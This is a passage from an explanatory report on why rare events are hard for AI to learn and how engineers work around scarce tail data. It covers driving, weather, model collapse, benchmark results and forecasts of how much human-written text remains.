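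Wu and Hilton could measure these errors only because their models were tiny, with at most four layers. They ran more than four billion random inputs through each model to learn the true probabilities. Doing the same for a large commercial model would be extremely expensive, and nobody can write down the distribution of everything its users will ask.

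## Ways to get by with fewer recorded rare events

A learner that needs k examples of an event with rate p needs about k/p observations. Engineers can reduce that number by making the event more common in the training data than it is in the world, or by building a learner that needs fewer examples. Which approach is practical depends on why recordings of the event are scarce.

### What limits collection

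In driving, money is the main limit on recording rare events. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported a total of nearly 200 million driverless miles. A company that sells equipment to carmakers can collect data faster, because the cars' owners do the driving. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) mentions daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. At 25 miles a day each, they would cover 200 million miles daily, and an event that happens once in 100 million miles would happen about twice a day. The event would be useful for training only if the car recorded it in enough detail.

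A rare disease that affects one person in a million has about 8,000 living patients worldwide, too few for a learner that needs 10,000 cases, even if every case were recorded.

Researchers have only one historical record of great earthquakes and financial crises to learn from. The world has had five earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more since 1900, and at that rate a hundred would take about 2,500 years. More seismometers would provide more detailed data on each future earthquake, but would not increase how many occur.

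Sometimes it would be possible but wrong to collect examples of a rare event. At the American rate of about one death per 100 million miles, recording a hundred fatal crashes would take about ten billion miles of driving, and at least a hundred people would die. Developers therefore have to learn from crash-test dummies, near misses and simulations.

### Giving rare examples more weight

Oversampling shows the learner the same rare examples more often, and reweighting makes each of them count for more in the loss. Neither adds information, but both can help the learner use the rare examples it already has, which ordinary training tends to neglect.

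*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) takes this idea to its extreme by minimising the largest loss on any training example instead of the average. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, fixing a model's only failure in a thousand examples lowers the average loss by 0.001 but the maximal loss by 1.

The method works like a game between the learner and a program that chooses its training examples. The program starts by giving every example the same weight. At each step, it draws one example, half the time uniformly at random and half the time according to the weights. The learner trains on that example, and the program raises the example's weight if the learner did badly on it. Examples the learner still gets wrong therefore come up more and more often.

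Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested this on about 274,000 small images, roughly a tenth of which showed faces, and kept a tenth of the images for testing. Ordinary training still misclassified 0.13% of the training images after 14,000 passes through them, while the new method misclassified none after 30 passes. On the test images, the new method's error was 0.14% (about 38 mistakes), compared with 0.35% (about 96) for ordinary training. Ordinary training is slower because a model with an error of 0.13% has something to learn from only one image in 769. Only about one in 12 random batches of 64 images contains such an image, whereas about half of each batch in the new method consists of images that are difficult for the model.

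These images were unusually clean, however, because Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler had first trained another network and discarded every image it got wrong, which probably removed most of the wrong labels. With real data, a single mislabelled image can determine the maximal loss, and training may then focus on fitting that mistake. They suggest training on a random subsample that is small enough to miss all the bad examples but large enough to include many rare ones. In their worked example, this has a 97% chance of working if the rare examples outnumber the bad ones by about 4,600 to one. A developer with a hundred examples of fallen riders could not meet that condition if even one label were wrong. They also suggest letting the learner ignore a limited number of examples, but those might include the fallen riders.

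### Searching an archive for failures

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose "scenario boosting" as a way to concentrate on rare failures without chasing bad labels. It looks for the worst kind of situation instead of the worst single example. If s is a scenario such as "motorcycle rider lying in the road", and G(s) is a supply of varied examples of it, then the aim is to find the model that minimises

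the maximum, over all scenarios s, of the average loss on examples from G(s).

Taking the maximum over scenarios makes training focus on the one the model handles worst, however rare it is. Averaging within each scenario prevents one strange or mislabelled clip from dominating training.

Nobody can list all the scenarios in advance, so Mobileye uses Meteor, a software agent built around a model that handles both images and text, to search for them. The archive contains millions of hours of driving. For each clip, a model has already written a description of about 120 words and given scores for properties such as visibility and rarity. Meteor then works through the following steps:

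1. It examines a failure of the current driving model on the training data and proposes a cause. In one example, the driving model seems to need to see a head, torso and legs before it recognises a person.
2. It writes search queries that should find more cases of the same kind, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It retrieves matching clips from the archive and selects the most informative ones.
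4. It runs the driving model on these clips. If the loss is much higher than usual, it accepts the proposed cause, and otherwise it treats the original failure as a fluke.
5. It passes the clips to the learner for training. If the archive has too few, a generative model makes more, with different lighting, weather and positions of objects.

The search can greatly reduce the work of finding and labelling examples, but the archive must already contain them. If one in a million twenty-second scenes shows a fallen rider, a million hours of driving would contain about 180 such scenes, but probably no example of an event a thousand times rarer. Mobileye does not try to train for "black swans", its term for combinations of conditions too unusual to recur.

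The search could also miss some failures. Meteor starts from failures on the training data, so a kind of event missing from that data cannot trigger it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name, but a network might also fail because of a texture or pixel pattern that has no obvious name.

The objective also works poorly for ambiguous scenes, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider common in driving. If drivers pass a kind of obstacle on either side equally often, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 on every recording, which could be far above its average elsewhere. Meteor's test would then count the scenario as a failure, and the learner would keep training on it even though it had nothing left to learn from it. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss for each scenario would solve this, but developers rarely know what that loss is.

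Scenario boosting is sensible and fits the evidence that ordinary training neglects rare cases, but neither of Mobileye's posts contains any test results. A convincing independent test would train two copies of a driving model for the same length of time, one on clips chosen by Meteor and the other on clips chosen by a simpler search, then compare them on real rare scenes that neither copy was trained on.

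### Where simulated rare events come from

A simulator can produce as many rare events as its users like, but it needs a source of information about what those events look like. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes as the cameras and lidar (laser scanners) on Waymo's cars would record them. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo's driving system trains on unusual scenarios in these simulated worlds. Engineers can request scenes in plain language, and Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

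The model could hardly have learned about elephants from Waymo's own driving data. That knowledge comes from Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, in which elephants are presumably much more common than on American streets. Waymo then trained the model further to turn this knowledge into lidar data. This raises p by drawing on a different source of recordings. Waymo can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what its own sensors would have recorded, so it can use other people's footage of rare events.

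This knowledge is likely to be less reliable where video is also scarce. Many videos show what an elephant looks like, but few show how one reacts to an approaching car, and a realistic-looking elephant that behaves wrongly could teach a driving system the wrong response. Waymo's announcement contains demonstrations but no measurements of how well the generated scenes match real ones or whether training on them reduces failures in real traffic.

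In weather forecasting, physical equations can provide information about rare events. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, studied heatwaves in PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. Waiting for extreme heatwaves to occur by chance in such a model is slow, because an accurate estimate for a once-in-a-thousand-years event takes at least 10,000 simulated years. So they trained an AI emulator, a fast imitation of PlaSim, on 100 simulated years and used it to choose which simulations to continue.

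The researchers started 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July, aiming to produce extreme heat in the first week of August. At regular intervals, the emulator forecast how each simulation would turn out, and the program copied those that seemed likely to end in a heatwave and stopped some of the others. As in importance sampling, the program corrects for this when it calculates the final probability. If it makes four copies of one simulation, each copy counts a quarter as much.

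With 400 simulations, this method gave accurate estimates for heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years. Lancelin and colleagues could check this because PlaSim needs little enough computing power to run 50,000 times without selection. A set of 400 unselected simulations gave accurate estimates only for heatwaves that occur at least about once in 50 years. For events that occur once in 10,000 years, the new method was mostly over 100 times more efficient, although by one measure the gain for France was at most about 25-fold.

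The emulator could not have done this alone, because when Lancelin and colleagues used it to simulate heatwaves directly, it gave the wrong frequencies even for events that occur about once a decade. In the combined method, it is used only to choose among PlaSim's simulations, so a bad forecast wastes computing time without distorting the expected result. The information about extreme heat therefore comes from PlaSim's equations, and any error in them would carry over into the estimates. Lancelin and colleagues did not test how realistic PlaSim's most extreme heatwaves are. They suggest that simulated extremes of this kind could also be used to train better emulators, which would then reproduce PlaSim's errors.

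In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) instead started from a real storm, Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022 and reached Canada. They wanted to know how different the weather would have had to be for Fiona to turn west and hit the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with corrections learned from past weather, and adjusted its starting conditions a thousand times. Each adjustment made the two-day forecast more like Sandy, while a penalty discouraged large departures from the real weather.

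The altered Fiona turned sharply towards the coast, and its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy. Changes to the surrounding weather mattered much more than changes to the hurricane itself. This is one detailed example of a storm that has never happened, but it does not show how likely such a storm is. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting temperatures, none of the forecasts came close to it. The storm also depended on a mass of cold air about as cold as any that weather balloons over Virginia had measured at that time of year. The model was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, so the storm's strength is also uncertain.

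An emergency planner could use the altered Fiona to rehearse an evacuation, and a forecaster could add it to a training set. An insurer needs to know how often such storms occur, so a method that tracks probabilities, like Lancelin and colleagues', would be more useful, provided the underlying climate model is realistic.

### Model collapse

Training on generated data is risky when the generator was itself trained only on the same kind of data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes "model collapse", which happens when each model trains on the output of the one before. The models first lose the tails of the original distribution, and later their output becomes more and more uniform.

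Rare cases disappear first because of chance. Suppose a generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, and a certain word appears once in that data. A new dataset of the same size, produced by the generator, has a 37% chance of not containing the word. If the word is missing, the next model cannot learn it from that dataset, and neither can any model after it.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of generations before a word disappears from the models' output grows roughly in proportion to how often the word appeared in the original data. The table applies their formula to a chain of models in which each generation's output completely replaces the previous data.

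| Times the word appeared in the original data | Chance that it survives 1 generation | 10 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow for fairly common words. For a word that appeared only once, it is fast.

Real generators can lose rare cases even faster, because developers often set them to avoid unlikely words. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) extended Hutter's theory of long tails to include this kind of loss. In the earlier example with a Zipf exponent of 2, a sample of 10,000 observations had a missing mass of about 0.7%. A generator that only copies what it learned from this sample can never produce the missing kinds of case, so a new learner trained on its output cannot get its error below about 0.7%, however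 many generated examples it sees. Each further round of training on generated output adds about the same loss.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the prediction on transformers that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. The frequencies of the answers follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 2, so large divisors are rare. A transformer trained on correct answers kept learning new divisors as it got more data. One trained on another transformer's answers levelled off and missed some of the rarer divisors.

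Their theory also covers mixing real data with generated data. However small the share of real data, the error starts to fall again once the mixture contains about as many real examples as the generator was trained on. From then on, the error falls as if the learner had trained on the real examples alone. In this model, then, the generated data do no lasting harm, but they don't help with rare events either.

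Experiments have also shown that keeping real data helps. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text that its predecessor had generated. Its performance got worse, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round. Without the original text, later models produced more and more of the text that the first model was likely to generate, along with some that it would almost never have generated. This improbable text came from accumulated errors and formed a false tail, which a simple measure of diversity might not distinguish from the real one.

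Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the usual experiments are unrealistic because they discard old data at every generation. New text on the internet adds to old text rather than replacing it. They trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. The loss rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or fell when the generated stories were added to the originals and those from all earlier generations.

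They also proved a version of this result for linear models. If the data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the second generation adds at most a quarter as much error as the first, the third at most a ninth, and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

These results are good evidence against the claim that generated data will make future models useless, but weaker evidence about rare events, because they concern the average loss, which can stay almost constant while a model forgets something rare. The children's stories were also a poor test of rare cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them in simple language, so much of the variety of human writing was missing from the start. In another experiment, on pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop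 it. The generated faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories.

Since then, much of the dispute has turned out to be about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers. Two groups of researchers even disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the most catastrophic outcomes. Schaeffer also worked on the study of accumulating data, so *Position* is not an independent assessment of that study, but even *Position* warns of "very real threats to tails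 of the data distribution".

Papers from 2026 mostly agree about the two extremes, replacing all real data with synthetic data and accumulating everything. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes accumulation as stable in the long run. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) compares the options on a different task, which is to choose the variables in a real dataset that are useful for prediction. Keeping some real data worked better than replacing it all, and accumulating everything gave the smallest losses when the final model also trained on the recycled labels.

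It is less clear how much real data is enough. The 2026 review cites evidence that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause some collapse, and a proof that stability depends on a high enough proportion of real data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a test that may better resemble the future internet, in which new real data keep arriving but generated data arrive faster. The real share falls from 100% to 15% over six stages, and the test measures how many stages pass before performance drops below a set level.

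*Position* (2026), a paper about communities whose languages have little written text, argues that losses in the tail would harm these communities first because their languages and dialects already lie there. A small drop in overall diversity could erase most of what a model had learned about such a language.

Model collapse is therefore a reason to keep the original recordings and to measure performance on rare cases separately, but it does not rule out synthetic data. The simulations of heatwaves and storms avoid the problem because their equations supply knowledge that the historical record lacks. Waymo's elephant comes from videos outside its driving data. A generator trained only on a company's existing recordings can show a fallen rider from those recordings in rain or at night, if it has learned about those conditions from other scenes, but it cannot supply kinds of events that the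 recordings lack.

### Learning from fewer examples

The other way to save data is to lower k. A learner needs fewer rare examples if it has already learned most of what it needs from common ones. In Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's example, a face detector learns what eyes, noses and mouths look like from ordinary photographs. Those photographs may not show which of these features a face must have, so the detector could still mistake a watermelon with two dark spots for a face. It needs a few rare examples of this kind only to choose between the rules that fit all the ordinary photographs.

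Suppose a detector's rule can require any of four features, namely eyes, a nose, a mouth and skin colour, and the correct rule requires all four. Every rare non-face lacks exactly one feature, and each feature is missing from at least an eighth of them. With 33 rare examples, there is a 95% chance that each feature is missing at least once, in which case only the correct rule fits all the data. So k is about 33 even if the detector has to be almost perfect. If there were also wrong rules that failed on only one rare case in 10,000, the detector would need tens of thousands of rare examples to rule them out.

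Even in the favourable case, collecting 33 examples at random still takes about 33/p observations. Knowledge from common cases reduces this total, but it remains proportional to 1/p. The learner also has to fit all 33 examples, so Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prefer to minimise the maximal loss. A learner that minimises the average loss might stop improving while it still gets most of the 33 wrong.

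The heatwave experiment shows that a model can learn something about rare events from common ones. The emulator trained on only 100 simulated years, which had about a 1% chance of including a once-in-10,000-year heatwave. It could still tell which simulations were heading toward one, probably because the weather patterns that lead to extreme heat resemble those that lead to ordinary heat. The emulator needed few or even no examples of such extremes for this ranking task, but it could not estimate how often they occur. In the earlier experiment with FourCastNet, training on strong cyclones from one ocean helped the model forecast strong cyclones in another, but training on weak cyclones alone did not.

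Neither experiment measured how k changes as rare examples are added. Retraining FourCastNet with one, ten and then a hundred strong cyclones would measure this. The model failed completely when trained without any, but if ten were nearly as good as all of them, a shortage of recorded cyclones would matter much less than that failure suggests.

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general collection of data, applies the same principle on a larger scale. A driving model that has learned from billions of pictures of people, motorcycles and roads should need fewer pictures of fallen riders than one that starts from nothing. But the pretraining data must contain something relevant. CLIP models were less accurate on concepts that were rare in their training data, so pretraining may help least with rare cases, where it is most needed. For facts, a system can avoid much of this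 problem by looking them up, because one document may be enough.

Engineers can also build knowledge into a system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a recording of a human driver contains very little information about why the driver acted. A model trained only on such recordings may learn to stop when the cars around it stop, without learning to look for the cause. It could then fail when its car is the first to reach a fallen rider. If engineers also train the model to detect people and track objects, it learns more from each recording. They can then add a rule against driving into people, and the model needs rare examples only to recognise a person in an unusual position.

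Built-in knowledge is most useful where people understand the causes of an event well enough to write them down. The equations for air and heat apply to weather that nobody has recorded, so they can make up for a short record. Seismologists know a good deal about how rock breaks, but they cannot measure the stress along a fault many kilometres underground well enough to calculate when it will slip. Economists have no comparable equations for a banking panic, and the rules and habits of banks change after each crisis, so the few recorded panics may be a poor guide to the next one.

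## Whether scarce tail data could limit progress toward general capability

A shortage of recorded earthquakes limits earthquake forecasting. It takes a longer argument to show that a shortage of rare examples limits AI as a whole, and that argument has four premises:

1. General capability requires handling a long tail of tasks.
2. Handling a task in the tail requires data on that task.
3. The supply of such data grows more slowly than the need for it.
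4. Nothing else can take the place of such data.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known defender of a view like this. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he argues that neural networks handle cases near their training examples but fail on cases far from them. He thinks nobody who understands this can believe that general intelligence is close, because "as yet we have no general solution to the outlier problem". One of his examples is a car crash involving an overturned double trailer. A person would have seen that something big was blocking the road, but a network trained on few pictures of overturned trailers may not recognize one. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus expects the same problem in medicine and with household robots.

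Marcus blames the learner more than the supply of data. He thinks explicit rules handle outliers well and that the mind combines such rules with something like a neural network. So he rejects the premise that nothing can replace tail data, and his conclusion applies only to current methods.

Casado and Bornstein, investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, report in *Taming the Tail* (2020) that, at some point, developers may need ten times more data for a twofold "subjective improvement". They call this relationship exponential, but if the improvement means halving the error, and each further tenfold increase in data halves it again, it is a power law with an exponent of 0.30. That is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues published for language models two years later. The tenfold figure is anecdotal, and the article is about profit, since an AI company may spend most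 of its effort on rare requests that each bring in little money. Casado and Bornstein do not claim that progress will stop, and they wrote when few companies used large pretrained models in their products.

Others reject the argument or its conclusion. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) expect developers to use up the public stock of human text, but think developers will probably find ways around the shortage. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes claims by Elon Musk and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the data are exhausted or have peaked.

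### Whether general capability requires the tail

If general capability means competence at most tasks, weighted by how often they come up, a system could have it and still fail at nearly all rare tasks. Suppose a job involves 100 tasks a week, and each has an independent 2% chance of being one the system cannot handle. The system would get through only about 13% of weeks without a failure. An employer who wants to leave the system unsupervised needs it to handle much rarer tasks than that definition requires.

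An AI system doesn't need to handle as many rare cases if the employer keeps some people to deal with them. Casado and Bornstein recommend passing exceptional cases to a person, as automated cars do with remote operators, or restricting what users can ask for. Even Marcus is happy to fly in an aircraft whose autopilot does most of the flying, as long as it has a crew. But a system that can do 98 tasks in a hundred then has to recognise the two it can't. Models have been poor at this with obscure subjects, as o1 was in an experiment by Toroghi and colleagues.

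The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could meet that definition without mastering rare tasks in advance if it learned each one quickly when it came up. The premise that general capability requires mastering rare tasks in advance is therefore sound for a system that has to work alone from the first day, but much weaker for one that can ask for help or learn as it works.

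### Whether a rare task needs its own data

The most direct way to test this premise is to give a system tasks that are new to it. The ARC Prize Foundation released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what the goal is. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of the games.

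The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), put the best AI score at launch at 0.50%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. That result is not comparable with standard-harness scores, such as the 7.8% that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

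OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol also did far better when its harness let it keep its reasoning and condense long histories. Some of the low scores on new games therefore came from losing information about earlier play, a problem that more training examples would not necessarily have fixed.

Astra also needed little experience of each game. On the second harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The number of actions is a rough measure of k when a task is new to the learner.

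Research mathematics has a similar history. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026.

Taken literally, the premise is therefore false unless the hidden games had leaked. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation guards against leaks by reporting top scores only on unpublished tasks.

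The better objection is that both tests consist of tasks a model can practise. A program can immediately check whether a player has won a game or a mathematical answer is correct, so developers can invent thousands of similar games and problems, let a model attempt them, and reward its successes. ARC Prize points out that its games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. By contrast, a family that gets advice on handing a business to its children may not find out for ten years whether the advice was good, and no program can check it in the meantime.

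This objection changes the premise to "handling a rare task requires practice on similar tasks". That is more plausible, but it is much less of a threat to progress where developers can create the practice tasks themselves.

Some driving specialists think reasoning can replace much of the data. Tech Brew (2026) quotes one of them, Olson, who says general vision algorithms handle strange sights fairly well, and the harder cases involve human behaviour. He says a learner driver has about six hours of instruction and can then reason through unfamiliar situations. Marcus agrees that a driver needs general rules such as "don't run into big things", but doubts neural networks can acquire them.

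Astra's play is evidence against that doubt. Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in its own compact notation, and when it could run code, it wrote programs such as a maze solver. Marcus could reply that a network that writes and runs explicit rules resembles the hybrid system he recommends. But Astra worked out those rules by playing the games, without a large collection of examples of each one.

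Scarce data can still limit a model where no rule supplies the answer. A model cannot deduce a minor poet's birthplace, and FourCastNet could not extrapolate from weak tropical cyclones to strong ones.

### What the gap between 50% and 80% success measures

Solving new tasks some of the time is easier than solving them reliably. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compares models with human experts on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long experts take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

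METR sorts its tasks by length, not by rarity, so the gap is not clear evidence that rare cases cause the model's failures. A model that succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks might have an 80% chance on each one. It might instead always succeed on four-fifths of them and always fail on the rest, which is the pattern that missing data would produce.

Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether a model has the same chance of success on every task or fixed gaps in its ability. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model makes about eight attempts at each task. If a model had an 80% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all eight attempts on about 17% of tasks and fail all eight on almost none. If it had fixed gaps, it would either succeed every time or fail every time on each task. However, a task that the model always failed might be difficult without being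 rare.

A model also has more chances to make a mistake on longer tasks. If serious mistakes came at a constant rate per hour, a model that completed half of 16-hour tasks would complete 80% of 5.2-hour tasks. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is shorter, which suggests that the tasks also differ in difficulty, but the horizons are too uncertain to establish this.

METR estimates horizons by fitting a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. The table extends a logistic curve through the 16-hour and 3-hour horizons to higher success rates and compares it with the constant-rate assumption.

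| Success rate | Task length on the logistic curve | Task length with a constant rate of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 14 seconds | 83 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolated, not measured, and their values differ by a factor of four to six depending on the assumed curve. *How to game the METR plot* also criticises the logistic assumption, arguing that it almost guarantees that a model which solves one more task will appear to continue the trend. Still, the table shows that a model with a 16-hour horizon could fail often on short tasks, and even an 80% success rate is below one nine of reliability (90%).

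Reliability has nevertheless improved quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. It estimates a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, so o3 would have failed more than half of three-hour tasks, while Mythos Preview fails about a fifth. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, but its new estimates for older models generally fell within the uncertainty of the old ones (METR, 2026). If persistently difficult rare cases are limiting software agents, they have not stopped this improvement so far.

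### How much human text remains

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of text by multiplying the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of text on a page. This gave 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, and that reusing it could be equivalent to having up to five times as much text. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, rising to about 400 trillion by 2028.

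The largest training sets in 2024 contained 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues therefore expected developers to be using the whole stock of text sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. Training smaller models on more text than usual would bring the date forward by about a year. Private messages and social media could raise the total stock to 3,000 trillion tokens, before any adjustment for quality, but this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half because demand grows so fast.

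The forecast has held up well, as far as outsiders can tell. Epoch AI, the research institute behind it, lists 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later, 2.4 times as many. At that pace, a training set would reach 300 to 400 trillion tokens between late 2027 and early 2028. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025, but 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss model, so the larger figure may not be comparable.

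Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still cites the range from 2026 to 2032. It also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the training set sizes for several of their most demanding models, so outsiders cannot check how much text they use. It cites an estimate that AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025, so a growing web does not imply a growing supply of human text. Researchers have begun to plan for scarcity, and *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) describes the field as entering "a new data-constrained regime".

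However, even a large stock of text can contain few examples of something rare. If one web page in a billion states a fact, an index of 250 billion pages contains about 250 such pages, and a quality filter that keeps 10% to 40% leaves 25 to 100. A small model that needs 100 exposures to memorise a fact could at best barely memorise this one, and could not memorise one ten times rarer. Waiting for more text would hardly help, because *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives the growth of web text as only 3% a year. The public web therefore limits what such a model can memorise. The limit is higher for larger models, and a system that can look facts up avoids it.

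People can also write new text about rare subjects. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, so hiring writers is an impractical way to enlarge the total stock of text. But a hundred 1,000-word articles on each of a million obscure subjects would total only 100 billion words. About 14,000 people could type that in a year at the same speed, although researching the articles would take them much longer.

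### Repetition, users and practice

Developers can also get more from the text they have. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing power. When they repeated the text too many times or made the model too large, it fitted the training text too closely and got worse on new text. They corrected this with weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small, at up to about 30 times the usual strength. They then trained several models and averaged their predictions.

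They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best version of this approach. That figure comes from extending fitted curves to infinitely many, infinitely large models. In a more practical test, which involved further training on mathematical text, a group of models that reused 4 billion tokens outperformed the standard method with 73 billion.

Choosing better text helps too. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that training repeatedly on a filtered collection can beat training on a collection ten times as large.

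These gains are in average performance. Training sixteen times on the same collection adds no new kinds of cases, so the missing mass stays the same. A filter may even remove the only pages about an obscure subject.

Deployed systems are a better source of new kinds of cases. Casado and Bornstein advise companies to build an "edge case engine", which detects unusual inputs, finds similar ones, has people label them and retrains the model. If a model has a billion conversations a day, a task that comes up once in 100 million conversations appears about ten times a day, or 300 times a month. These conversations show what the user wanted, but often not what the right answer was or whether the advice worked. Villalobos and colleagues also warn that training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy.

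Having many users helps more when they share the same tail. Casado and Bornstein found that companies analysing factory floors often needed a separate model for each customer or assembly line. Ten thousand factories could then produce an enormous amount of data, but very little of it would help predict a rare fault on one particular line.

Practice environments need no recordings of people. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. AlphaZero learned board games this way. According to Villalobos and colleagues, AlphaGeometry trained entirely on synthetic data from attempts to solve geometry problems. An environment's designer can make a rare situation as common as needed, which removes the factor of 1/p.

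But the designer must think of the situation, or write a program varied enough to generate it, and provide a reliable way to score the result. Otherwise some situations will still be rare in the practice data, as some board positions were in AlphaZero's. Villalobos and colleagues think it is unclear how far success in fields with reliable scoring will carry over to fields where answers are hard to check.

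### How long each nine would take

If error falls as N^(−α), where N is the amount of data, a tenfold cut in error takes 10^(1/α) times as much data. If the amount of data grows by a factor of g every year, this takes

years per nine = 1/(α × log₁₀ g).

Epoch AI now gives a growth rate of 3.7 times a year for language-model training sets, faster than the 2.4 in the 2024 forecast. With an exponent of 0.5, each nine needs 100 times more data, which takes 2/log10(3.7), or about 3.5 years, at the newer rate. The last row uses the growth rate of web text, which would set the pace if developers had already used all of it and had no other source.

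| Growth of data per year | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 times | 1.8 years | 3.5 years | 18 years |
| 2.4 times | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 26 years |
| 1.03 times | 78 years | 156 years | 779 years |

The exponent makes a tenfold difference, but an end to rapid data growth would make a larger one. Human text alone cannot sustain that growth for long. Starting from 36 trillion tokens, adding one nine at an exponent of 1 takes 360 trillion, roughly the entire effective stock of human text. At an exponent of 0.5, it takes 3,600 trillion, more than the 3,100 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the whole web, including the parts search engines cannot reach.

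Better methods would shorten these times. If the 5.17-fold saving from repetition and averaging held at full scale, it would equal about 15 months of growth by a factor of 3.7 a year, but a developer could get that saving only once.

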